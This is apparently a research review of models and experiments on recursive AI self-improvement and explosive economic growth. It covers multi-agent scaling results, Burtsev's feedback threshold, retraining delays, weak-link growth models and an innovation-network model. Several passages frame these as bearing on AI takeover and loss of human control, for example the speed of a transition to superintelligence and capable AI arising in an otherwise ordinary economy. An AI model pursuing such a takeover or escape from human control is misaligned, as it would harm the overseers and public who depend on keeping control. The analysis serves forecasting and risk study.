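Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress in a fixed time. Several experiments in 2026 came close to this. *Agensh* (2026) gave teams of agents six hours to rebuild existing programs. On the document converter pandoc, one agent's version passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents reached 51%, and 1,024 agents reached 55%. Eight agents took 90 minutes to pass 30% of the tests, and 128 agents took 30 minutes. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4, though the coarse checkpoints make this estimate rough.

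*AIRA_2* (2026) predicts the scores of AI research agents with a formula that includes the logarithm of the number of agents. Each doubling of the team adds a fixed amount to the underlying measure of performance, so the percentage gain shrinks as the team grows, much as Trammell would expect. But the researchers chose the logarithm because it seemed a natural form, and they required scores to level off at 100, so the formula is weak evidence about very large workforces.

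Gains also vary by task. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat a single agent on three of four tasks, including by 21% on one programming contest. They did no better on the fourth, improving a small language model, which is the task closest to AI research. Letting agents communicate helped on some tasks but did not stop progress from leveling off. On one task, a team whose members periodically discarded their working history finished 15% ahead of agents working separately.

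That result suggests that better organization can raise the limit, and other experiments support this. When agents in *AReaL-RSI* (2026) shared results and took specialized roles, the low-level chip programs they wrote ran with 2% to 28% less delay than those of agents exploring independently. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in teams of up to nine, in which one agent hires and directs the others. The teams reached about the same average scores as a single agent generating the same amount of text, in roughly a third of the estimated time, but they brought no benefit on coding benchmarks. Two other models without this training each scored lower on 12 of 16 benchmarks when put into the same kind of team. Developers can evidently train models to cooperate, so a limit measured with today's agents may not hold for later ones.

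Zarov and colleagues also report that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow. Very large groups can therefore contribute to a single hard problem. However, it is unclear from this example how much longer a thousand agents would have taken, and a proof, unlike a new training method, does not require a training run.

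### Burtsev's limit on amplification

A better algorithm cannot speed up AI research until it is part of a working system. Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this delay, τ, in a model of the feedback loop. He defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R_AI = χ·a / h

The term a is how strongly better AI could raise later research productivity, and χ is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment. Their product is the feedback gain. The term h is the rate at which further progress gets harder. (Burtsev writes h as σ, which is unrelated to the elasticity of substitution that σ usually denotes.) A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle if R_AI is above 1, and the effect dies away if R_AI is below 1.

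Suppose a company gets slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Call this extra gain ξ, and let v be the underlying pace of progress. Then

dξ/dt = −v·h·ξ(t) + v·χ·a·ξ(t − τ)

The extra gain makes further progress harder at once, but it helps research only after the delay τ. If ξ grows at a constant rate s, the equation becomes

s + v·h = v·χ·a·e^(−s·τ)

When research is extremely fast, v·h is so large that s on the left hardly matters. The pace v then cancels out, leaving

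s = ln(R_AI) / τ

With an R_AI of 2 and a six-month cycle, s is about 1.39 per year, so the extra gain cannot double in less than six months, no matter how many researchers or chips the company adds. The company could speed this up only by shortening the cycle or raising R_AI.

This limit allows faster growth than it seems to. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so doubling the extra gain squares the company's efficiency advantage. A company that was 10% more efficient than it would otherwise have been would be 21% more efficient after six months and 46% after a year. If the formula still held, the company would be 4.6 times as efficient after two years, but the formula is exact only for small gains.

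The limit also applies only when research is already very fast. At the starting point of Burtsev's main scenarios, an R_AI of 2 would double the extra gain in about nine years. As capability grows in these scenarios, feedback strengthens and progress speeds up. In the most extreme scenario, the time between human-level AI and superintelligence on Burtsev's scale falls from 72 years without feedback to 0.45 years with it. That is less than one six-month cycle, so the delay does not rule out a very abrupt transition. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback for illustration, and nobody has measured it.

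Burtsev finds that a loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration shows, which counts against the skeptics. With an R_AI of 1.1 at the same starting point, the extra gain would take almost 90 years to double, and nobody could distinguish that from ordinary progress. Steady growth on benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that the threshold is far off. But fast growth does not prove that a company has crossed it either, since more chips or researchers can speed up progress without raising R_AI.

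Companies can also be above the threshold together when each is below it alone. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement there, through the company's own research, and 0.4 times as much at the other company, which learns from it. Each company alone has a reproduction number of 0.7, but the pair has 1.1. In Burtsev's scenarios, a network of companies that share their advances takes 2.8 years to go from human-level AI to superintelligence, while secretive companies take 6.1 years despite more research effort and shorter cycles. Measurements inside one company could therefore miss a feedback loop across the industry.

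Burtsev's model also gives skeptics some support. If researchers keep working within one approach to AI, they use up its possibilities, h rises, and R_AI eventually falls below 1. A new approach could start the process again.

### Shortening the cycle

Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. In the standard model with an r of 2 and a first doubling of six months, the fourth doubling takes 2.6 months, and each later one takes less. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capabilities can become infinite at a finite date only if the time for one trip around the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. If the loop includes a training run of fixed length, the dates in the standard model are therefore wrong. But growth could still be faster than exponential, as in the example of the squared efficiency advantage.

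Eth and Davidson reply that companies can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would still slow progress. Suppose software efficiency must double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. The company needs one more doubling to halve the length of its training runs, so each doubling of the overall pace takes six doublings of efficiency instead of five, or about 20% longer. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of efficiency, retraining has a much larger effect, because the company needs two doublings instead of one.

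A simple simulation in the same study gives longer delays. It starts with software progress at about ten times today's pace and assumes that the pace doubles with every three doublings of efficiency. Without retraining, efficiency becomes infinite after about five months. With retraining, this takes about 16 months if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about 10 months if that run lasts 30 days.

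The two calculations differ because the first assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up, while the simulation starts with fast research and long runs. Retraining would therefore delay an explosion most if automation arrived suddenly, the case that most worries people who expect an abrupt loss of control. Even then, an 11-month delay would leave little time to respond.

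These estimates assume that a training run with half the computation takes half the time. That may not hold, because some training steps must happen in sequence, and Forethought acknowledges that retraining could then slow an explosion much more. But some improvements don't need a new training run. If fine-tuning, better tools or more efficient ways of running a model reached the automated researchers within a month, Burtsev's minimum doubling time at an R_AI of 2 would fall from six months to one. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these workarounds can achieve.

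### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher, expects the self-improvement loop to lose efficiency at many points. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, he accepts that AI is transforming research and could soon replace most remote workers, but predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

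He argues that AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that, in the later stages of training, over 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, which researchers must gain without making the model worse at other things. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), written in response to *AI 2027*, he describes a small dataset from his own work that was meant to teach a model to follow instructions but unexpectedly improved its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that no simple measure of progress would have led to.

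Lambert also cites Amdahl's law to argue that adding more agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 to 400 tasks a day. He expects AI managers to have the same problem. He also expects political friction, because people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing, but he considers this a smaller obstacle.

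The evidence since then is mixed. Lambert wrote that it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 AI workers at one problem, and OpenAI did so within months. But the weak gains from parallel agents on small language models fit his view better. A reader replying to his 2025 essay pointed out that *AI 2027* already allows for messy research by assuming that people working without AI would need about five years to get from automated coding to automated research. An AI system that fully matched the best researchers would, by definition, also have their intuition. Lambert's objections about judgment are therefore mainly reasons to expect full automation later, but his argument about parallel agents would still apply after full automation.

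## Jones and Tonetti's growth model with weak links

Lambert's objections concern work inside AI companies. Growth economists apply a similar argument to the whole economy. Producing almost anything takes many tasks, and the essential ones that still need people, called weak links, limit how much machines can add. The usual illustration is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber O-rings brittle. Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development (1993) takes its name from the accident.

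Charles Jones is the Stanford economist whose 1995 rule for productivity growth underlies the standard model. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he uses weak links to explain why computers have changed growth so little. He notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one to invert.

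Jones thinks it distinctly possible that AI will speed up growth, but only after it has removed the vast majority of weak links. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, draws the conclusion in its title. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and neither electrification nor the internet changed that rate for long.

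### What unlimited software would be worth

Suppose software became free and unlimited overnight while everything else stayed the same. If a group of tasks accounts for a share s of GDP, making it unlimited multiplies output by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and output rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 1.02. Unlimited software would therefore make the country about 2% richer.

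Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same formula to all cognitive work. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and the two economists assume that half of this pays for work a person could do remotely on a computer, so s is a third. The table shows how much output would rise:

| σ | Unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
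|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. They base this on studies of how easily firms replace labor with capital, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Firms in those studies could also automate additional tasks, which makes replacement easier, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower. Jones and Tonetti also cite the share of national income that goes to the owners of computers, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently even as computing power grew enormously. If σ were above 1, that share should have risen. Critics of a low σ point out that computing's share has risen in AI research, so the value for the whole economy may not apply there.

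The 2% in the software example covers only the tasks software does today. It leaves out the tasks that better software could take over, and taking over more tasks is the main thing people expect of AI. The 19% for cognitive work holds only if the people AI replaces produce nothing afterward. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, output could rise by as much as 78%.

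### Switching tasks from people to machines

The model builds on a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who treated AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. In their model, automation spread at a pace set outside the model, and neither people nor machines got better at any given task. They showed that bottlenecks could hold back growth, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu later allowed machines to get better at given tasks.

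Jones and Tonetti go further by making the pace of automation a result of the model and fitting it to US data. Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes:

output of a task = (machine productivity × machines) + (human productivity × workers)

A firm gives a task to machines once they become cheaper than people. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving at the task and people hardly do.

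Jones and Tonetti use this idea to break down growth in the total factor productivity of US private business, which averaged 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. They estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks, and capital received 35% of income. The automation effect is therefore 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.3 points. Everything else, including people's own improvement, contributed about −0.1 points.

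This estimate requires knowing how quickly firms automated. No official statistics record that, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. In private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did.

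If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Machines would have become very good at a fixed set of tasks, but progress on the rest would have been limited by how slowly people improve.

The 87% estimate depends heavily on its inputs, falling to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rising to an implausible 134% if σ is 0.5. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum advantage of machines drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the data no longer show that automation mattered much. The estimate has also changed between versions. After the two economists presented the paper in February 2026, Balsinde, in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarized it as "around half". The March version still includes a warning that the numbers may change.

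### Two speeds and three endings

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Part of the economy's output pays for research, research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks and raise output. In the model, research needs the same mix of tasks as goods production, so firms automate both together.

In the simulations' slow scenario, machines everywhere improve at the rate they have in private business since 1950. In the fast scenario, they improve at the rate they have in the computer industry, where their advantage over people grew by 9.5 points a year. Charles Jones (2026) calls the fast scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere" in his May slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The table uses figures from those slides, which are newer than the March paper's, except for the last entry in the fast scenario, which comes from the paper.

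| | AI continues the past | Moore's Law Everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.7% a year |
| Growth later on | 3.0% after several decades | 7.3% in 2030, 13% in 2040 |
| Income in 2040, compared with steady 2% growth | 4% higher | 3.2 times as high |
| Income in 2060, compared with steady 2% growth | 15% higher | infinite, unless some essential tasks always need people |

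Growth accelerates in both scenarios, but in the slow one it does so slowly that hardly anyone alive today would notice. The March paper puts growth in that scenario at only 2.5% in 2075. The estimate for income in 2060 has been fairly stable, at 19% above trend in Jones's February slides, 13% in March and 15% in May. The fast scenario begins with growth at more than twice the actual US rate, so its dates are illustrative rather than forecasts from the present.

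At each speed, Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities for the last human tasks:

- Machines eventually take over every task. Growth then explodes, after about two centuries in the slow scenario and by about 2060 in the fast one.
- People always do 3% of tasks. Growth speeds up for a while, then falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves improve.
- The human share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. In the slow scenario, growth keeps rising for a very long time toward a limit of about 19% a year. In the fast scenario, it explodes.

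In the slow scenario, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from growth statistics which one the economy was on. The tasks that humans still do sharply limit output in this model. With a σ of 0.3, unlimited productivity at 95% of all tasks would raise output only about 3.6-fold.

This slowness comes from weak links, not low returns to research. The value of r for machine productivity is about 1.4 in the slow scenario and 3.3 in the fast one, both above the standard model's threshold of 1. But machines do only some of the tasks, so improving them has only a weak effect on output and further research.

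Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the whole loop with a number, Φ, which must exceed 1 for growth to explode in their third case. It is approximately

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1−σ)) / g

where h is the rate at which people improve (0.5% a year), x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the growth of total output (3%). In the slow scenario x is 1.7%, which puts Φ just below 1. In the fast scenario x is 4%, and Φ is about 2. By this formula, an x of 1.75% would be enough to push the slow scenario over the threshold. An estimate that comes from a language model's reading of economic history cannot be that precise. Historical data therefore cannot rule out an eventual explosion, though they do suggest it would take a long time to develop if automation continued at its past pace.

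### Benjamin Jones on research fields

The economy-wide model treats all research alike. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the same reasoning to individual fields, from cancer drugs to software design. In his model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. He assumes a fixed research budget, which a laboratory can shift toward whatever is still expensive. If AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks, research speeds up by

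(1 / share of costs that the other tasks account for)^(1/(1−σ))

With a σ of 0.5, the exponent is 2. Research machines of all kinds, from computers to microscopes, account for about a third of research spending, and people for the other two thirds. Suppose machines do half of all research tasks to begin with:

| Change | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| Half of the existing machine tasks become infinitely productive | 1.44 times |
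| All existing machine tasks become infinitely productive | 2.25 times |
| Machines also take over 25% of human tasks | 4 times |
| Machines also take over 90% of human tasks | 225 times |
| Machines take over every human task but get no better than they are now | 2.25 times |

In this example, a tenfold acceleration is impossible until AI can do about half of human researchers' tasks, however productive it is at the tasks it can do. Automating more tasks beyond that point greatly reduces the productivity required. If AI takes over 80% of human tasks, machines about ten times as productive as today's are enough. The last row of the table shows that automating more tasks without making machines more productive also has little effect.

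The value of 0.5 comes from an earlier study, where it was roughly the median across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study measured how different people's contributions combine, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. As further evidence, Benjamin Jones notes that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that pace.

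He expects the outcome to vary by field. Superintelligent AI might multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work. In drug development or particle physics, the need for experiments would hold it back. AI research resembles both groups, because it produces software but tests it on expensive chips. If salaries make up a third of an AI company's research costs, as in the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and AI does all of the staff's work for free, the formula with a σ of 0.5 gives a speed-up of only 2.25 times, even when the company spends the saved salaries on chips. As before, the result depends on σ, which nobody has measured well for AI.

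The share of tasks AI can do is easier to measure. Benjamin Jones suggests using tests such as PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system in his 2025 account could do 21% of them. Figures like this go out of date quickly, and replicating a paper is easier than deciding what to study.

Faster research in one field would face a second bottleneck in the wider economy. A tenfold acceleration in software would add little to national income if housing, health care and energy advanced as slowly as before, so AI would have to transform many fields at once to raise growth dramatically.

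### Objections to using the past as a guide

Dominic Coey accepts the model as an account of past growth but doubts that it can predict the effects of AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that its building blocks would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years earlier. He was discussing an early version, in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. He makes five criticisms:

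- New ideas improve machines at every task according to one fixed pattern. In practice, companies would aim research at the weak links, because removing those would pay best.
- AI research has no feedback loop of its own, since the model does not distinguish ideas about AI from any other ideas.
- The model takes the difficulty of finding ideas from decades of data. AI might make ideas easier to find by combining existing work, or help researchers choose better experiments.
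- The model has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment while the human workforce grows slowly.
- Within each task, machines can only replace people. In practice the two often work together, so better machines might also make people more productive at the weak links.

Coey acknowledges that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them. The fast scenario, which was not in Jones's February slides, addresses part of the third criticism by letting machines improve far more quickly than they have across the economy. It does not address the second criticism, which matters most for forecasts of loss of control. As in Epoch AI's GATE, a company in the model cannot automate AI research first and then use the result to automate everything else, so the model cannot show whether that sequence would be decisive. A rival growth model that gives technological research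 its own feedback loop does produce an explosion.

Digital workers would help only with tasks that don't require a body. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for several decades, including calming a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Most of these require physical presence, so a lot depends on how soon robots can do them.

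Bayesian Investor, a blog that responded to a newer version of the paper in July 2026, says that even the fastest scenario assumes the last essential tasks are automated late. Its author expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fast scenario, because he thinks general-purpose robots will match typical workers around 2030. Once no essential task needs a person, a low elasticity of substitution between tasks no longer ties growth to human labor. He also notes that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect much of the recent progress in AI.

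His reasoning about the model is correct, and the model would also produce explosive growth if full automation arrived by 2030. But he gets that date largely by extending trends in cognitive tests to physical work, with only a few demonstrations of robot dexterity as support. Data from 1950 onward cannot settle that question either.

Weak links in the wider economy also restrain AI research less than they restrain GDP. An AI company needs chips and electricity to train a better model, but it doesn't need kindergartens to be automated. If software alone could sustain the loop of AI improving AI, most of the weak links that keep growth slow in the simulations would not affect it.

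### Slow benefits and fast harms

Charles Jones warns that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they delay its benefits, because damage to a single link can do great harm. Someone could use an AI system with superhuman programming skills to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI had automated most of the economy.

Under the formula behind the software example, with a σ of 0.5, unlimited software would raise output by 2%, but losing 90% of existing software would lower it by about 15%. With a σ of 0.3, the gain is 0.9% and the loss about 51%. A lower σ means stronger weak links, which reduce the gain from improving one task and increase the loss when it fails. Weak links are therefore both a reason economists doubt an explosion in growth and a reason to worry about AI that excels in only a few areas.

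Jones thinks societies probably spend far too little on reducing the catastrophic risks of AI, including the risk of losing power to systems more capable than people. US policy analysts often value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, this would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. Jones acknowledges that the calculation leaves out how effective the spending would be, but he considers spending a third of 1% of US GDP, or about $100 billion a year, easy to justify.

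## A growth model in which automating AI research does produce an explosion

Growth theory can also support the opposite conclusion. Dominic Coey found that the weak-link model leaves out AI research that feeds back into itself and digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes both. In its main simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years.

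Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, who also wrote Forethought's study of the software-only loop, built the model with the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek. Korinek did this research at the University of Virginia and has since moved to the Anthropic Institute.

### A network of research sectors

The model divides research into sectors, such as software, computer hardware and the general technology that the rest of the economy uses. As in the standard model, ideas get harder to find as each sector advances. Each sector has its own returns to research, r. The economists call this an innovation network because progress in one sector can make research in another more productive.

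The supply of AI workers connects the sectors. Better software lets each chip run more of them, better chip designs let each dollar buy more computing, and a richer economy can afford more chips. In the technological loop, AI workers improve software and hardware, which increases the supply of AI workers. In the economic loop, AI workers raise output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

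Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, a non-mathematical piece based on Halperin and Houlden's work, puts the rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The hardware loops look stronger but are slower, because engineers need time to turn a new design into working chips and building a chip factory takes years.

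### The condition for explosive growth

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter article about the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the condition in terms of money. Growth explodes when each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

With several sectors, the calculation has to follow an improvement as it spreads from one to another. Suppose AI does all software research, where r is 0.8, and 5% of chip research, where r is 5. A 1% increase in AI workers then raises effort in chip research by 0.05%, and an r of 5 turns this into a 0.25% improvement in chips. Better software and better chips both increase the supply of AI workers, so they have the same effects:

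| | After a 1% improvement in software | After a 1% improvement in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software improves by a further | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Chips improve by a further | 0.25% | 0.25% |

With software research alone, a 1% gain would lead to another of 0.8%, then 0.64%, and so on, for a total of 5%. With chip research alone, the gains would shrink even faster. With both, the first 1% leads to gains of 0.8% in software and 0.25% in chips, which increase the supply of AI workers by 1.05%. The next round adds 1.10%, and each later round adds more than the one before.

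The four numbers in the table form a matrix. Once the balance between the sectors has settled, each round is the previous one multiplied by the matrix's dominant eigenvalue. Growth explodes if this eigenvalue is above 1, and here it is 1.05. In a model with one fully automated sector, the eigenvalue is r.

### Why a little automation elsewhere can be enough

The economic loop adds further terms. In a simplified version of the model, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 1, the dominant eigenvalue is

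f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_G·r_G/(1 − α) + f_Y

Each f is the share of human tasks that AI has taken over, in software research (S), hardware research (H), research on general technology (G) and ordinary production (Y). Capital's share of income is α. Dividing by 1 − α accounts for the way better technology raises output, which pays for more capital, which raises output again.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised 2025), a literature review, gives estimates of r of about 5 for semiconductors and about a third for the economy as a whole. With these values, plus an r of 1 for software and an α of 0.4, automating the same share f of tasks in every sector produces an eigenvalue of 7.6·f, which passes 1 when f is about 13%.

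Davidson and colleagues also get a threshold of 13% in their own calibration. They find that automating 8% of tasks would double the long-run growth rate, so the last few percentage points before the threshold matter far more than the first few. They also find that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much toward an explosion as automating one in ordinary production, compared with five times as much in the simplified formula.

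The threshold depends heavily on the r of 5 for chips, which comes from comparing the growth of chip efficiency with the growth of the industry's research workforce. Trammell and Korinek point out that this comparison is valid only if chip research gained nothing from advances in other industries. If r for chips is 2 instead, the threshold in the simplified formula rises to 22%.

The same formula shows how much the 5% contributes when AI does all software research. The table gives the dominant eigenvalue for different values of r in software:

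| Automation outside software research | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 5% of tasks | 0.93 | 1.13 | 1.33 | 1.53 |
| 5% of tasks, with an r of 2 for chips | 0.78 | 0.98 | 1.18 | 1.38 |

If AI automates work on software alone, growth explodes only if r for software is above 1, and the evidence on that is inconclusive. An r of 0.67 is enough if AI also does 5% of the work elsewhere. At the chess estimate of 0.83, growth would fizzle out in the first case but explode in the second.

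The six-year figure depends on the speed of the loops as well as their strength. Davidson and colleagues calibrate the simulation to recent trends in AI. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown 3.3-fold a year, and an estimate that software efficiency triples each year. Together these trends multiply effective compute about tenfold a year, or a millionfold in six years, even without any acceleration. If the loops are only just strong enough, output could take many decades to become infinite. Davidson and colleagues describe the six-year result as an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation.

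Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI research cannot run far ahead of the economy that supplies it. The model partly supports them, because feedback loops outside software can decide the outcome. But AI would not need to do most ordinary work before growth took off. In the simplified formula, chip research provides about three quarters of the boost from the 5%, so most of the necessary automation could take place inside one industry. The waves of job losses that Erdil and Barnett expect as a warning might therefore not come first.

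### What separates this model from the weak-link model

The 13% threshold and the six-year simulation both leave out bottlenecks. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 1, the tasks that people still do slow growth but never cap output. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that bottlenecks are important and would weaken the loops, an effect they call endogenous dampening.

Suppose AI does tasks that account for 5% of a sector's costs. If σ is 1, each additional 1% of AI workers raises output by 0.05%, however many there already are. Once there are ten times as many AI workers, the effect drops to about 0.005% if σ is 0.5, and to about 0.0002% if σ is 0.3, as in the weak-link model.

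AI can make up for this by taking over new tasks. Trammell and Korinek explain the mechanism with the earlier model that Jones and Tonetti built on. As machines take over tasks, people concentrate on the ones that remain, which loosens the bottleneck. If machines take over a share x of the remaining human tasks each year and capital is plentiful, output grows by about x/(1−σ) a year. With σ at 0.3, output grows 2.4% a year if x is 1.7%, and 29% if x is 20%. For growth to keep accelerating, x must keep rising or AI must finish the last human tasks. Davidson and colleagues accordingly find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough, but they do not show that it will.

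The models make different assumptions on three points:

| | Weak-link model | Innovation network |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.3 | 1 in the main results |
| Automation | at first, 1.7% or 4% of the remaining human tasks each year; later pace determined within the model | all software research and 5% of other tasks, by assumption |
| Research | one kind, which uses the same mix of tasks as production | separate sectors, each with its own returns |
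| Earliest date for infinite output | around 2060 | within six years |

The difference in σ matters most for economic growth. At a σ of 1, the constraint on growth in Jones and Tonetti's model would disappear. The pace of automation also matters. In the weak-link model, an explosion comes more than a century earlier at the fast scenario's pace than at the slow scenario's.

Software research can instead be modeled as its own sector. If AI does every task in that sector, no human weak link remains there, so software could improve explosively even if σ in the wider economy were 0.3, provided that r is high enough and a shortage of experimental compute does not prevent it. GDP would barely respond, but the explosion could still be decisive for loss of control, because very capable AI systems could exist in an economy that looked much as it does now.

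The history of automation suggests that σ is low. If σ were 1, each task would earn a fixed share of national income, and capital's share would rise roughly in step with the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' share of tasks in American private business more than doubled between 1950 and 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. The task estimates come from a language model, but they would have to be badly wrong to be consistent with a σ of 1. The stronger argument for Davidson and colleagues' view is therefore that AI will take over new tasks much faster than earlier machines did, because a general-purpose system might learn a new job without anyone designing a new machine for it.

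### Automating research alone

Trammell and Korinek compare machines that replace people in production with machines that replace them in research. Automating production would greatly raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this transformation but, in their words, "may not produce it in isolation".

The reason is the low return to research in the economy as a whole. If r is a third and production still needs people, fully automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. With the population growing by 1% a year, technology would improve by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%.

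Automating production as well makes the loop stronger. If machines do all research and σ is 1 in production, growth explodes when r/(1 − α) is above 1. With both r and α at a third, the ratio is 0.5. It passes 1 when capital's share of income exceeds two thirds, which would require machines to take over about half the work people now do. The skeptics are therefore right, at the economy-wide value of r, that an explosion needs broad automation. Davidson and colleagues get a much lower threshold because they assume research yields far larger gains in chips and software than in the average industry.

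Trammell and Korinek give other reasons why automated research might have a higher r. A large AI system could consider combinations of ideas that no single brain can hold. Human research has also drawn in less able people as it has expanded, whereas a company could copy its best AI researcher. After adjusting for this decline in average ability, one estimate they cite puts r at about three fifths instead of a third, but still below 1.

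Even a temporary boom might have lasting effects. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. The virtual researchers could speed up the development of machines that replace people in production, which would make the acceleration permanent.

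But virtual researchers might also run out of data to learn from. Much of the recent progress in AI came from text on the internet, and further progress may require data about what people learn on the job. Research would then depend on activity in the wider economy, however many researchers a company could run. Faster innovation also gives each innovator less time to profit before a rival overtakes it. If that time becomes too short, investors have little reason to fund the next advance.

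### Revenue as a source of compute

The finances of AI companies offer a partial test of the economic loop. Better models are evidently bringing in money that these companies use to obtain more chips. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third, according to the amended securities filing described in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company has committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments, according to *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026).

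The filing also shows where the loop weakens. Quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144% to 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to compute bought under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the cost of the short-term compute at $5 billion. When chips are scarce, part of any additional spending goes to higher prices instead of more compute.

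Competition is also already reducing revenue growth. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, about a tenth of the increase it would otherwise have had. This is a mild form of the problem Trammell and Korinek describe, and so far it has not discouraged investment.

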